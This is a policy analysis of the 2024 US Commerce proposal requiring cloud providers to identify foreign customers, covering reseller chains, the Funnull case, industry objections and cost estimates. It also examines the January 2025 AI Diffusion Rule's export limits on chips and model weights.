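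The remedies fit the narrower definition better. A is supposed to close the reseller's account and end the relationship, but it has no account or relationship with C, so it could only threaten B.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) had asked for more than the narrow definition would deliver. It called for procedures to verify "any foreign person acting as a lessee or sub-lessee". C is a sub-lessee because it rents from B, which is itself a tenant, and in ordinary usage D is one too because it rents from C. The 2024 rule text does not use the word "sub-lessee". Commerce quoted it when explaining why it would treat American resellers as providers, but that treatment covers only people who rent from American resellers. For foreign resellers, Commerce relied on Biden's 2023 order, which it summarised as covering anyone who obtained an account from a foreign reseller. That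 clearly includes C, but it includes D only if C is a foreign reseller too.

The wider definition seems the better reading, because a rule's text normally counts for more than the explanation printed with it. But it would have been hard to apply, because the proposal did not require B to impose a CIP on C, or even to tell A about C before the next annual form. A careful provider would have required B by contract to bind anyone it resold to, and to make them bind their own resellers in turn. Commerce could have required such a clause in one sentence, and the omission suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of chains with one reseller.

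The result changes if the firms in the chain have different nationalities or sell something else:

| Chain below A | Who must identify C | Who must identify D |
|---|---|---|
| B is an American reseller, C is a foreign reseller | B | C, under B's supervision |
| B and C are both foreign resellers | B, under A's supervision | Under the narrow definition, nobody; under the wider one, C, with A responsible for ensuring it |
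| B is a foreign reseller, C is an American reseller | B, under A's supervision | C, which answers directly to Commerce |
| B is a foreign reseller, C is a foreign firm selling an application | B, under A's supervision | Nobody |

When B is American, C has an account with a U.S. provider and is a foreign reseller under both definitions. When C is American, it is a U.S. provider regardless of who supplies it, so Commerce can penalise it for failing to identify D. The dispute over the definition therefore matters only when one foreign reseller supplies another. Someone who wanted to hide could arrange this fairly cheaply by using two shell companies in different countries.

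An American C is also an unreliable safeguard, because it could be a Delaware shell company with a foreign owner. An owner who set it up to shield D would be unlikely to verify D's identity. B would have to identify that owner, which would at least give investigators a starting point. But if the owner hired an American to hold the shares and B believed the paperwork, B could treat the account as exempt.

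### Firms that sell an application

Suppose C runs a photo-retouching website. D can upload pictures and get them back but cannot install software on the machine, so C is not selling IaaS. On the most natural reading of the proposal, C is not a reseller either, and nobody has to identify D. This makes sense for a rule aimed at hackers, because D cannot use the retouching service to break into a network.

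The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and similar businesses, wanted Commerce to say this explicitly. The proposal defined a reseller account as one whose holder offers the provider's products to others "in whole or in part", and most online applications are partly made of rented computing. The coalition complained that Commerce had given no guidance on when a firm has added enough of its own to be selling something new, and worried that even a website with a comment box might count as a reseller. That seems unlikely, because visitors who type a comment are not running their own software.

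Platforms for programmers are a harder case. Some let a customer write code in a browser and run it on machines that the platform rents from someone else. If C offers such a service on its fifty chips, D can do much of what it could do with a rented server. BSA (2024), a software trade group, asked Commerce to exclude all platform services and finished applications, arguing that they offer predefined software and carry little risk. This argument is good for finished applications but much weaker for a platform that runs whatever code D writes. Under the exclusion, C could easily have avoided identifying D by adding a programming tool to its servers and calling the result a platform.

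The AI reports would have reached slightly further than the identity checks. They would have covered training "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, so if C trained a large model for D as a service, B would have had to report the training run once it knew about it. The report would have named C, but probably not D unless C had told B who the model was for.

### What A can know about B's customers

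BSA objected that American providers "do not have visibility into a reseller's environment" and so cannot judge whether a reseller is making a good-faith effort to prevent misuse. It asked Commerce to remove the duty to close a reseller's account on that ground. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that the reseller usually handles contact and payment, so the owner of the machines may have no reason to collect customer data. It added that resellers treat their customer lists as valuable and would suffer commercially if they had to share them with their suppliers.

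The coalition's fear about customer lists is mostly misplaced. B would identify C and keep C's file, while A would collect only B's program and certification form. The form could still hurt B, because it would show A how many customers B had, which foreign markets it served, and some details of accounts it had not verified, and A may well be competing with B for the same customers. Commerce could have avoided this by letting foreign resellers send their forms straight to the government.

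BSA had a stronger case. A can read B's written program, but A can't learn from it whether B's staff follow it. Commerce also gave no method for deciding whether keeping a reseller "increases the risk" of misuse, and arguably every reseller increases it a little. But the duty to close an account would begin only when A received evidence, and A can receive a complaint about an attack without seeing inside B's systems. A also knows which machine the attack came from, so it could ask B who was renting that machine at the time and whether B had checked their identity. If B repeatedly could not answer, A would have fairly good evidence that B's program did not work.

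This would leave A with little reason to look for problems on its own, since it would have nothing to act on unless it received evidence. Deliberately avoiding the facts would still count as knowledge, but such avoidance is hard to prove against a company that has just not built a tool to detect suspicious resellers.

### Funnull

Funnull, nominally an ordinary Chinese content delivery network, is an example of nested hosting. Its customers included fake trading platforms, gambling sites and phishing pages that imitated well-known shops. According to Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering*, Funnull rented over 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. In a few weeks of autumn 2024, more than 200,000 website names passed through its network, over 95 percent of them generated by software.

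Amazon and Microsoft took most of the addresses down within days or weeks, but Funnull kept getting new ones. In December 2024, nearly 40 percent of its addresses still belonged to the two companies. Silent Push, a security firm, calls the practice "infrastructure laundering". Criminal sites on big American clouds are harder to block, because a company that blocked all of Amazon's addresses would also lose access to many legitimate websites.

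Funnull apparently did not sign up as a reseller. Amazon told Krebs on Security (2025) that the people involved used fraud to obtain machines for short periods and never paid for them. Silent Push describes "IP mules", who set up or acquire accounts and rent addresses without revealing who they are for. In the running example, Amazon would be A, a mule would be B, Funnull would be C and a scammer would be D. Amazon would see many separate customers with no obvious connection.

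The reseller rules would have done little here, because Amazon cannot demand a CIP from a reseller it doesn't know it has, and a mule who stole an account would not have run one. Amazon's own sign-up checks might have slowed the mules more, but they would not have stopped someone from taking over the account of a customer who had already passed. Amazon declined to say whether Funnull's accounts were stolen, bought with stolen cards or obtained in some other way, so it is hard to estimate how much the checks would have helped.

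Even if Funnull had rented openly, Commerce would have faced two problems of definition. The first was that it was unclear whether content delivery networks counted as IaaS, because Commerce included them only in its explanation of the proposed rule, not in the rule's text. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that customers of these networks can't meaningfully run software on them. If that is right, Funnull wasn't selling IaaS and so, like the photo website, wasn't a reseller.

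The other problem is that "malicious cyber-enabled activities" meant attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. A phishing page that steals passwords fits this definition, as does an attack in which Funnull took over the web address of a popular code library and used it against more than 110,000 websites. But a fake trading platform persuades people to send money voluntarily and may not compromise any computer, so evidence that a reseller was full of such sites might not have triggered A's duty to close the account.

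The 30-day limit was also too long for customers like these. It suits a reseller with a yearly contract, but many of Funnull's addresses were gone in less time. Krebs on Security describes a similar pattern at Stark Industries Solutions, an internet provider that appeared around the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and concealed the source of cyberattacks. Experts said many of these attacks passed through American clouds. One pro-Russian group that favoured Stark's network was skilled at moving between new cloud accounts. Richard Hummel of the security company NETSCOUT said attackers can do their damage even if they keep an account for only an hour.

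The Funnull case weakens the claim that providers cannot see what happens behind a reseller. Silent Push mapped the network from outside, using public domain name records. A customer's website name pointed to a Funnull name, which pointed to another Funnull name, which pointed to the rented IP addresses. Anyone who looked up the Funnull names could see the addresses behind them. Zach Edwards, a researcher at Silent Push, was surprised that Amazon could remove more than 1,200 addresses without noticing that they all served the same network. He wanted cloud companies to take back every address used this way and ban the firm responsible from renting again.

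Finding Funnull this way still required knowing which names to look up. Silent Push acknowledged that it knew of no other way for the cloud companies to make the connection, apart from shared payment or contact details and whatever internal tools they have. The method also works only because scam websites need the public to find them. A customer who rents eight chips to train a model, or to probe someone's network, does not need a public website name, so this method would not find them.

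On 29 May 2025 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Funnull, saying that it bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and sold them to cybercriminals. American victims of scam sites linked to Funnull had reported losses of over $200 million, according to Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory Warning*. The sanctions named the middleman and forbade American companies to deal with it, which is roughly what a special measure under the 2024 proposal would have done. They did not keep the people behind Funnull out of American clouds for long. Security Boulevard's *Major Scam Network Triad Nexus Adapts Operations to Avoid U.S. Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the group was running its frauds again, focusing more on emerging markets, and using account mules to steal or acquire accounts at large providers, including Amazon.

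## The objections to the 2024 proposal and what became of it

The Commerce Department took comments on its proposal until 29 April 2024. Many critics were trade groups whose members would have had to check customers' identities. Several of them relied on a report that the president's advisers had finished four months before the proposal appeared.

### Whether identity checks would work

In December 2022 the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives, to study how foreign hackers abuse American infrastructure. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that making IaaS providers verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. State-backed hackers, who worry investigators most, are also the best at posing as Americans. They can use hijacked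 American internet addresses and American phone numbers, or break into someone else's server instead of signing up. The committee also heard that identity checks would increase demand for stolen identities and push some hackers to uncooperative providers abroad.

The committee had little evidence for this conclusion. Nobody showed it a rigorous study, it found no data for a comparison with identity checks at banks, and it admitted that the scale of the abuse was poorly documented. It was judging Trump's 2021 order, including the national identification numbers that Commerce later dropped. The government had no better evidence in favour of the checks. Some officials told the committee that the checks would standardise data collection and help them monitor threats, but one admitted having no data on whether they would be useful.

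The committee was hardly neutral either. According to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan for improved cloud*, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote the report with the chief executive of Broadcom. Amazon replied that Schmidt had acted as a committee member and that the members had approved the recommendations unanimously. A senior Biden administration official told The Record that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are. Mark Montgomery, who had run the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, doubted that anyone in the industry believed in higher standards for cloud computing.

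Neither of these replies shows that the checks would work. Bryson Bort, the founder of a security company, came closer, saying that KYC "adds a step, but doesn't unilaterally solve it". The committee's argument is good for state-backed hackers but applies much less to ordinary criminals, who have less money and patience for false identities. The evidence does not support the claim that the checks are "unlikely to decrease" abuse at all.

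*Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that hackers rent American servers partly so that their traffic looks domestic and escapes government surveillance. A hacker who moves to a foreign host loses that disguise. NSTAC acknowledged that such a move would create opportunities for some agencies as well as difficulties. Agencies that depend on American legal process would lose access to records, while those that collect intelligence abroad might gain.

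Identity checks at sign-up do nothing about existing accounts, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes a robust criminal market in stolen log-in details, often for dormant accounts. This supports the critics' preferred alternative of monitoring how accounts are used. CCIA and ten other trade associations asked Commerce in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024) to put more weight on the exemption for providers with abuse deterrence programs. The Institute's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* proposed a consortium in which large providers would look for suspicious patterns together, using AI methods designed to protect privacy.

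ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) repeated the group's 2021 warning that criminals would lie. It added that designers of identity checks should assume the people the government most wants to find will try hardest to evade them. This is sensible advice, and a provider could follow it by combining a light identity check with monitoring.

### What the checks would cost

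Commerce estimated in the proposal's impact analysis (Federal Register, 2024) that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought even the higher figure was far too low.

| | Commerce, low estimate | Commerce, high estimate | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | 25 | 1,837 | Possibly over 17,000 |
| New accounts to check per firm each year | 100 | 1,000 | Many times more, if web hosting counts |
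| Cost of one check | $39 | $39 | $500 to $4,500 at banks |
| Cost of developing a program | $9,440 | $9,440 | Upwards of $1 million for a smaller firm |

Commerce's low estimate can't be right. It assumes that five of the 25 providers already have a suitable program and that the other 20 each check 100 new accounts a year. That makes 2,000 checks a year for the entire American cloud industry. The high estimate is about 1.8 million checks, a more believable total. But Commerce reached it by assuming 1,000 accounts at each of 1,837 firms, nearly all of them from its doubtful count of telecommunications resellers.

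The coalition took its 17,000 firms from a census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. That category is a closer match for the cloud business, but it includes firms that only process data for others. If all 17,000 firms each checked 1,000 accounts at Commerce's price, the checks would cost about $660 million a year.

The cost of each check matters more. Commerce estimated that a check would take twenty minutes of an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, or $39. The coalition compared this with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. Commerce's estimate counts working time, but the banks must have counted the days from start to finish, because $4,500 would not pay for 210 days of work. At Commerce's hourly rate, the banks' costs would pay for about 4 to 38 hours.

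Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Nearly all the banks in the survey had at least 500 full-time employees on these reviews, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 a month. At 4,000 a month, a team of 500 completes eight per person, so these can hardly be quick checks on people opening ordinary accounts. A cloud provider's checks would range from close to Commerce's figure for a freelance programmer to close to the banks' figure for a holding company with owners in four countries.

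The coalition's argument about startup costs was stronger. Commerce estimated that developing a program would take 80 hours of a manager's time, and its tables include only managers and lawyers. Providers would also have to rebuild the sign-up process, connect it to a verification service and store identity papers securely. One unnamed coalition member estimated that this would take a year of engineering and more than $1 million. A single member's estimate may be high, but Commerce left this work out of its own.

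Commerce also made at least one plain error. It estimated the government's own cost at $409,200, based on two officials each spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance and was a senior cybersecurity official under President Obama, told The Record that similar rules had cost the financial industry billions after the September 11 attacks. He thought the national security concerns might justify similar spending in the cloud industry but wondered whether a cheaper method could achieve the same result. His organisation later signed the trade associations' letter against the identity checks. The Commerce Department could not show that the benefits would exceed the costs, because it lacked the data to quantify the benefits.

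### Why every customer would have to answer

As ITIF had warned in 2021, a provider could find its foreign customers only by questioning the American ones too.

Suppose provider A receives a hundred applications. Ninety come from Americans, nine from honest foreigners, and one from a foreign hacker who claims to be American. If A believes what everyone says, it checks only the nine honest foreigners and lets the hacker in. To catch the hacker, A has to verify the claims of all ninety-one people who say they are American.

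NSTAC asked its briefers whether they could tell foreign users from domestic ones by technical means and got no consistent answer. It concluded that companies cannot make this distinction quickly and accurately when accounts are opened automatically and in large numbers. Identifying foreign users is easier after an attack, when investigators have evidence to work with, but still slow and expensive.

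Commerce wanted providers to match their checks to the risk, so a provider might ask very little of someone renting a small server. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that Commerce had not said how little would be enough. Because the penalties were large, careful providers would ask for too much, and small ones would not know whether they were complying.

The coalition's alternative would have made the rule largely ineffective. It would have exempted all mass-market products. For other products, a provider could have treated a customer as American if the customer signed up from an American internet address, gave an American billing address, or simply certified that it was American. Any one of these would have been enough, so a foreign hacker could have avoided the checks by renting an American relay or falsely certifying that they were American, and providers would have been checking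 mainly honest foreigners.

### What providers can tell about a workload

Providers could avoid sorting people by nationality if they first sorted them by how much computing they used. This would do little against hackers, who need few machines. It is much better suited to the other half of the proposal, the reports on foreigners training large AI models.

The critics doubted that providers could make these reports. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that providers lack the means to monitor their customers' workloads and cannot know when someone is training an AI model. BSA added that contracts and some local laws limit what providers may look at.

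Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is used, and the researchers judged that providers could probably use this to recognise two kinds of very large job: training a model and running a finished one for many users. Providers could also estimate how many operations a job had performed. But without the customer's code or data, they could not tell what data the customer was training on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

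Heim and Egan, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed the 2023 scheme for identifying large AI customers, so they were not neutral either. The paper rates recognizing large training runs as only "likely feasible", and one unsolved problem it lists is that customers may disguise their work.

The two sides disagree less than it seems once one looks at what the AI report would have contained:

| Item in the report | Could the provider supply it without asking the customer? |
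|---|---|
| Main type of chip | Yes |
| Number of operations | It could estimate those used so far, but not the planned total |
| Start and end dates | It could probably see the start, but not the planned end |
| How the customer protects the model's weights | Generally no |
| The customer's past security incidents | Generally no |
| Whether the model could help with hacking | No |

The coalition went too far in saying that providers cannot know when customers are training models, but it was right that they cannot judge what a model will be able to do. Commerce estimated that a report would take twenty minutes on average, the same as an identity check. This seems far too short for a report that must cover four years of someone else's security incidents.

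BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, was more favourable to this half of the proposal than one might expect. It said KYC rules could play an important role in AI policy if they targeted the most capable models. It suggested a threshold such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. Foreign customers with access to that much computing power would report to the government themselves, and the provider would only check that they had. BSA accepted that the threshold would catch some harmless large jobs and miss powerful smaller models. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from a Georgetown University research centre, also recommended a threshold that BIS would adjust.

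BSA's plan fits with what Heim and colleagues thought feasible. The customer would supply details only it knows, and the provider could compare the claimed size of the job with the hours billed. Heim and colleagues would also have included American customers at the same scale, so providers would not need to work out who is foreign. To catch developers who split a job among several providers, they wanted providers to report in a standard form so that someone could add up the pieces.

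### Privacy and legal authority

The AI reports created a legal problem that the identity files mostly avoided, because providers would have sent the reports straight to Commerce, with the customer's name, address and payment details. The Stored Communications Act generally bars a provider from giving the government a customer's records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the type of record. BSA said that the proposal did not account for this law and that none of the law's exceptions seemed to fit. One exception covers disclosure with consent, so Commerce might have solved the problem by having customers agree to the reports when they signed up.

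BSA also wanted providers to keep identity records for at most 90 days after an account closed, instead of two years. A shorter period would leave fewer records for thieves to steal, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of keeping them, because investigators may not discover an intrusion until months after the hacker has abandoned the server.

People who briefed NSTAC also worried about foreign customers. They expected Europeans to see the checks as a new form of American surveillance. A European court, citing American spying, had already struck down one arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and its replacement had only taken effect in July 2023. The briefers feared that customers in emerging markets would switch to Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. One warned that people living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services in case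 their own security services obtained the records from the checks.

One American official replied that banks' foreign customers had not complained about identity checks. But banks in other countries follow similar rules, while NSTAC noted that internet companies elsewhere had no comparable duty. The objection would be much weaker if allied countries adopted the same checks. CSET recommended working with them on this, since hackers could otherwise turn to foreign providers outside BIS's jurisdiction.

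The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also questioned whether Commerce had the power to issue the rule. The emergency powers law covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, so the coalition argued that Commerce could not make providers collect information from Americans dealing with other Americans. It added that the rule would burden the flow of information across borders, which the law protects. The first argument would have been a serious challenge to the proposal, though a court might have accepted that finding foreigners requires asking Americans some questions. The second seems stronger for proxies, which only pass traffic along, than for rented servers.

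The coalition was more convincing on procedure. An agency may skip public comment on a rule that only explains an existing duty, but the technical conditions Commerce had put off would have decided which companies had to report AI training. The coalition also said that a rule with no evidence of benefits and badly underestimated costs would be "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use to strike down regulations. Commerce could have fixed both problems by seeking public comment on a proposed threshold and redoing its analysis of costs and benefits.

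### What happened to the proposal

President Biden left office without a final rule in place. Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025 but left his own Order 13984 of 2021 in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice dated 24 March, extended the emergency underlying Order 13984 for another year from 1 April and listed the order among the steps taken under that emergency.

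The two orders had supported different parts of the proposal:

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by American providers and resellers | 13984 | None |
| Exemption for abuse deterrence programs | 13984 | None |
| Special measures against foreign persons or countries | 13984 | None |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | Mainly 14110 | Lost its most direct basis |
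| Reports on AI training | 14110 | Lost its basis |

Commerce could probably still defend some duties for foreign resellers by relying on the term "sub-lessees" in Order 13984. The AI reports have no similar legal basis to rely on, but a president could revive them with a new order because the emergency powers law has not changed.

BSA and the eleven associations behind the CCIA letter had asked Commerce to handle the AI reports separately from the identity checks. The revocation instead removed the reporting part, in which BSA had seen some promise, and left the identity checks, which the associations had said would do little for national security.

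Commerce had apparently not issued a final rule by December 2026. Order 13984 set a deadline for proposing rules but none for finishing them, and it is unclear whether the government still intends to finish. The Commerce Department publishes an agenda of its planned rules, grouped by stage, but the proposal's current place in it, if it has one, is uncertain. MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026), a short summary of BIS's entries from July 2026, mentions copper tariffs, AI export controls and drones but no identity checks for cloud customers, though a summary that brief could easily have left them out. Neither an agenda entry nor an unfinished proposal creates duties, so American providers do not have to run the customer identification programs that Commerce described in 2024.

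## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

While the proposal on identity checks was pending, BIS also sought to influence cloud operators through chip exports. It had accepted in 2009 that renting out a computer is not an export, so it could not use export law to tell a data centre abroad directly whom to serve. But the data centre needs American-designed chips, and BIS can approve their export on condition that the buyer promises to keep them in a certain place, guard them, and turn certain customers away. A buyer that breaks these promises may not get its next order, which is a serious threat to any operator that plans to grow.

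### The data-centre program of October 2024

BIS set out conditions like these on 2 October 2024, when it opened its validated end user (VEU) program to data centres. A VEU is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so its suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. The program had previously served only companies in China and India. The new rule (Federal Register, 2024) let data centres apply in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, such as the United Arab Emirates, except those in Group D:5.

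An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this. It also had to describe its security, any dealings with blacklisted companies, and how much computing power each use would need. A cloud provider had to explain how it managed its tenants' access. The applicant's government had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the chips, and American officials could inspect the site.

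BIS would send each successful applicant a letter with conditions that matched the risk. Examples included a bar on people who work for countries of concern and a ban on providing "computing power above prohibited thresholds" to those countries or to entities of concern. The data centre would report twice a year on which chips it held, who its customers were and how they used the machines.

This came close to a KYC rule for cloud computing, and BIS did not have to claim that renting out computing power counted as exporting it. But it covered few companies, as BIS expected only ten applications. BIS would also set the most important terms separately for each data centre.

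### A licence requirement for the whole world

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, applied the same method almost everywhere. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. In May, BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), so nobody had to follow most of its requirements.

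The rule began with a licence requirement for advanced chips going to any country. The requirement covered chips above the 2023 rule's main thresholds for total processing performance (TPP). BIS then relaxed it by different amounts for three groups of countries.

The first group was the United States and eighteen partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company could generally buy chips without a licence if both it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in this group and the chips stayed there.

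BIS kept the existing licence requirement and presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, which include China and Russia. It also kept the 2023 requirement for foreign subsidiaries of companies from these places. BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that this requirement had outlasted the Diffusion Rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

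Every other country fell in between, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil. Law firms such as Perkins Coie called the partners Tier 1 and this middle group Tier 2 (*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). Buyers in the middle group could get chips in several ways. The table's last column converts each limit into H100s, at 15,832 TPP per chip.

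| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Processing Performance exception | Any buyer without a parent or headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | 26.9 million TPP a year for each corporate group | 1,699 |
| Ordinary licence | The same | 790 million TPP for each country from 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
| National VEU | The same, after BIS approval for each country | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
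| Universal VEU | Companies from the partner group, after one approval | Percentages of the company's own total | Depends on the company |

BIS would normally approve ordinary licences until a country reached its allowance of 790 million TPP, and refuse them after that. It could double the allowance for a government that promised to protect the chips. The allowance did not depend on a country's size, so India and Luxembourg had the same one. Each application had to include a purchase order, and the licence generally lasted one year, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of its country's allowance without using it.

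Chips sent to a VEU did not count against the country's allowance (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), so large data-centre companies had a strong reason to seek VEU status and accept its conditions. BIS set the national VEU limits to keep each company about twelve months behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

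A separate exception let private manufacturers receive chips to store or build into servers before shipping them to customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The manufacturers could not use the chips to train AI models.

### A small buyer in Warsaw

Suppose a hosting company in Warsaw wants 200 servers, each with eight H100s. Each server counts for 126,656 TPP, so the order comes to about 25.3 million and fits under the 26.9 million limit. The company could buy twelve more servers in the same calendar year, but for a thirteenth it would need a licence or have to wait until January.

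The company first had to certify to the seller that it would respect the limit and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user. Because the shipment exceeded 3.2 million TPP, the seller had to notify BIS in advance, and it had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. BIS did not have to approve the sale. The exception did not cover sales through distributors. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so the buyer could not get a second allowance by ordering through a sister company in Prague.

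In the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the certificate contains no promise about who may rent the chips. BIS justified the exception by saying that such quantities were well below what the most advanced models need. This is true of one year's purchases, because 212 servers running nonstop at full speed for a year would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of the 10²⁶ at which BIS began to control a model. But the allowance renewed every January. A company that used all of it in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would own about 5,100 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than eight months at full speed, though in practice it would take longer.

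### A large American cloud company

A universal VEU could build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries with a single approval, which BIS aimed to decide on within 30 days. In return, it accepted limits on where it put its computing power, measured by the total TPP of the advanced chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- at most 25 percent outside the United States and the eighteen partners
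- at most 7 percent in any single country outside that group
- for American companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States.

Take an American company that owns the equivalent of a million H100s and divides them like this:

| Location | H100s | Share | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 520,000 | 52% | At least 50% |
| The eighteen partners | 260,000 | 26% | No separate limit |
| Malaysia | 70,000 | 7% | At most 7% |
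| India | 70,000 | 7% | At most 7% |
| Brazil | 50,000 | 5% | At most 7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 30,000 | 3% | At most 7% |

The last four countries together hold 22 percent, so the company can still add some chips in Brazil or the Emirates, but Malaysia is already at the 7 percent limit. To put another 20,000 chips there, for a Malaysian total of 90,000, the company would need about 1,286,000 chips worldwide. It would therefore have to install about 266,000 chips in other countries, or more than thirteen for each one added in Malaysia. At least 123,000 of them would have to be in the United States.

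The percentages would have kept most of an American company's computing power in the United States and its close allies, while letting its foreign business grow as the company grew. For a company that wanted to expand in one particular country, they could have been more restrictive than the limits on a national VEU. By the end of 2025, a national VEU could have had about 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, while this much larger company could have had only 70,000. The American company could apparently have applied for national status instead, but it would have needed a separate approval for each country.

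The limits also covered only chips that the company owned. If it had rented another 30,000 from a Malaysian owner, those would not have counted towards its 7 percent. But if one company owned the chips and another operated them, both had to be VEUs, so the Malaysian owner would have had to get its own approval and stay within its own limit.

### What an approved data centre had to do

The security conditions were expensive to meet. A VEU had to meet roughly the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system that would bring someone within 15 minutes. The VEU had to check the background of anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military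 or intelligence services of a D:5 country.

A VEU also could not have ties to the military or intelligence services of countries such as China, and it had to report any investor from a D:5 country whose stake exceeded a low threshold. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from those countries, so it could not keep Huawei's AI chips as a backup in case it lost its American supply.

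Twice a year, each VEU had to account for its chips, including broken, lost and resold ones. An applicant for national status also had to show how it could prove that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips replied to a message from a secure server nearby. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. This test would detect a server that had been shipped to Shenzhen, but not remote use of a server by someone there.

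The conditions concerning customers were lighter than those of October 2024. National VEUs still had to list their customers when they applied and in each half-yearly report, but they no longer had to describe what each customer did with the machines. Universal VEUs did not have to list customers at all, so an American cloud company might have had to tell BIS more about a missing chip than about a customer renting ten thousand chips. BIS also promised not to add conditions of its own when it approved Universal VEUs.

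### The control on model weights

The rule also covered the weights of trained models. BIS worried that weights are easy to copy. Once a thief sends them abroad, nobody can get them back, and whoever receives them can run the model without thousands of chips.

The control applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting these weights required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse unless the recipient came from the partner group. Companies from the partner group could usually receive the weights without a licence and store them in a middle-group country if the building met the security conditions.

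BIS also claimed control over weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on controlled chips. A Beijing company that rented a Malaysian data centre and trained a model of this size there would need a licence to send the weights to China, even if it had written the code itself and no American had taken part.

One exemption could have weakened the control over time. BIS left out any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. It reasoned, persuasively, that nobody needs to steal a model that is no better than one they can download. But the threshold for closed models could rise each time a developer anywhere, including in China, published a more capable model.

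Because of this control, BIS added guidance for cloud providers to its list of "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions. The new red flag applied to providers who rented out machines to help train a model above the threshold for a customer from outside the partner group. The customer would probably want to export the weights to its home country, and if it did so without a licence, the provider might have helped it break the law. BIS told the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

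Sheppard Mullin's lawyers read the red flag as a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an illegal export, and so in effect as a restriction on serving Chinese AI developers, according to their National Law Review article. The wording is milder, because a provider who asked the right question could keep renting out the machines. But a Chinese customer would have had trouble giving a good answer, since BIS would presumably have refused it a licence to take the weights to China. Keeping the weights in Virginia would not have solved the problem either, because releasing them to a foreign employee there would have been a deemed export. BIS waived the licence requirement for deemed exports only if the recipient was a permanent employee of a company from the partner group.

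### What it required about Chinese customers

The Diffusion Rule did not make remote access an export. What a data centre could do for a customer from Beijing depended on how the data centre had obtained its chips:

| How the data centre got its chips | Its duties when it rents them to a Chinese company |
|---|---|
| Bought before the rule, with no VEU status | No new condition on the rental, though the control on model weights applies |
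| Partner-group exception | It must not rent them out for training a model above the threshold |
| Low Processing Performance exception | No specific condition on the rental |
| Ordinary licence | Whatever BIS wrote into the licence |
| Universal VEU | It must not train a model above the threshold for the customer |
| National VEU | The same, and it must name the customer to BIS |

The training ban covered every customer from outside the partner group, so a company from Warsaw faced the same ban as one from Beijing. VEUs also could not support human rights abuses, such as unlawful surveillance, or let the military or intelligence services of D:5 countries use the chips. The older bans on weapons work and dealing with sanctioned customers still applied.

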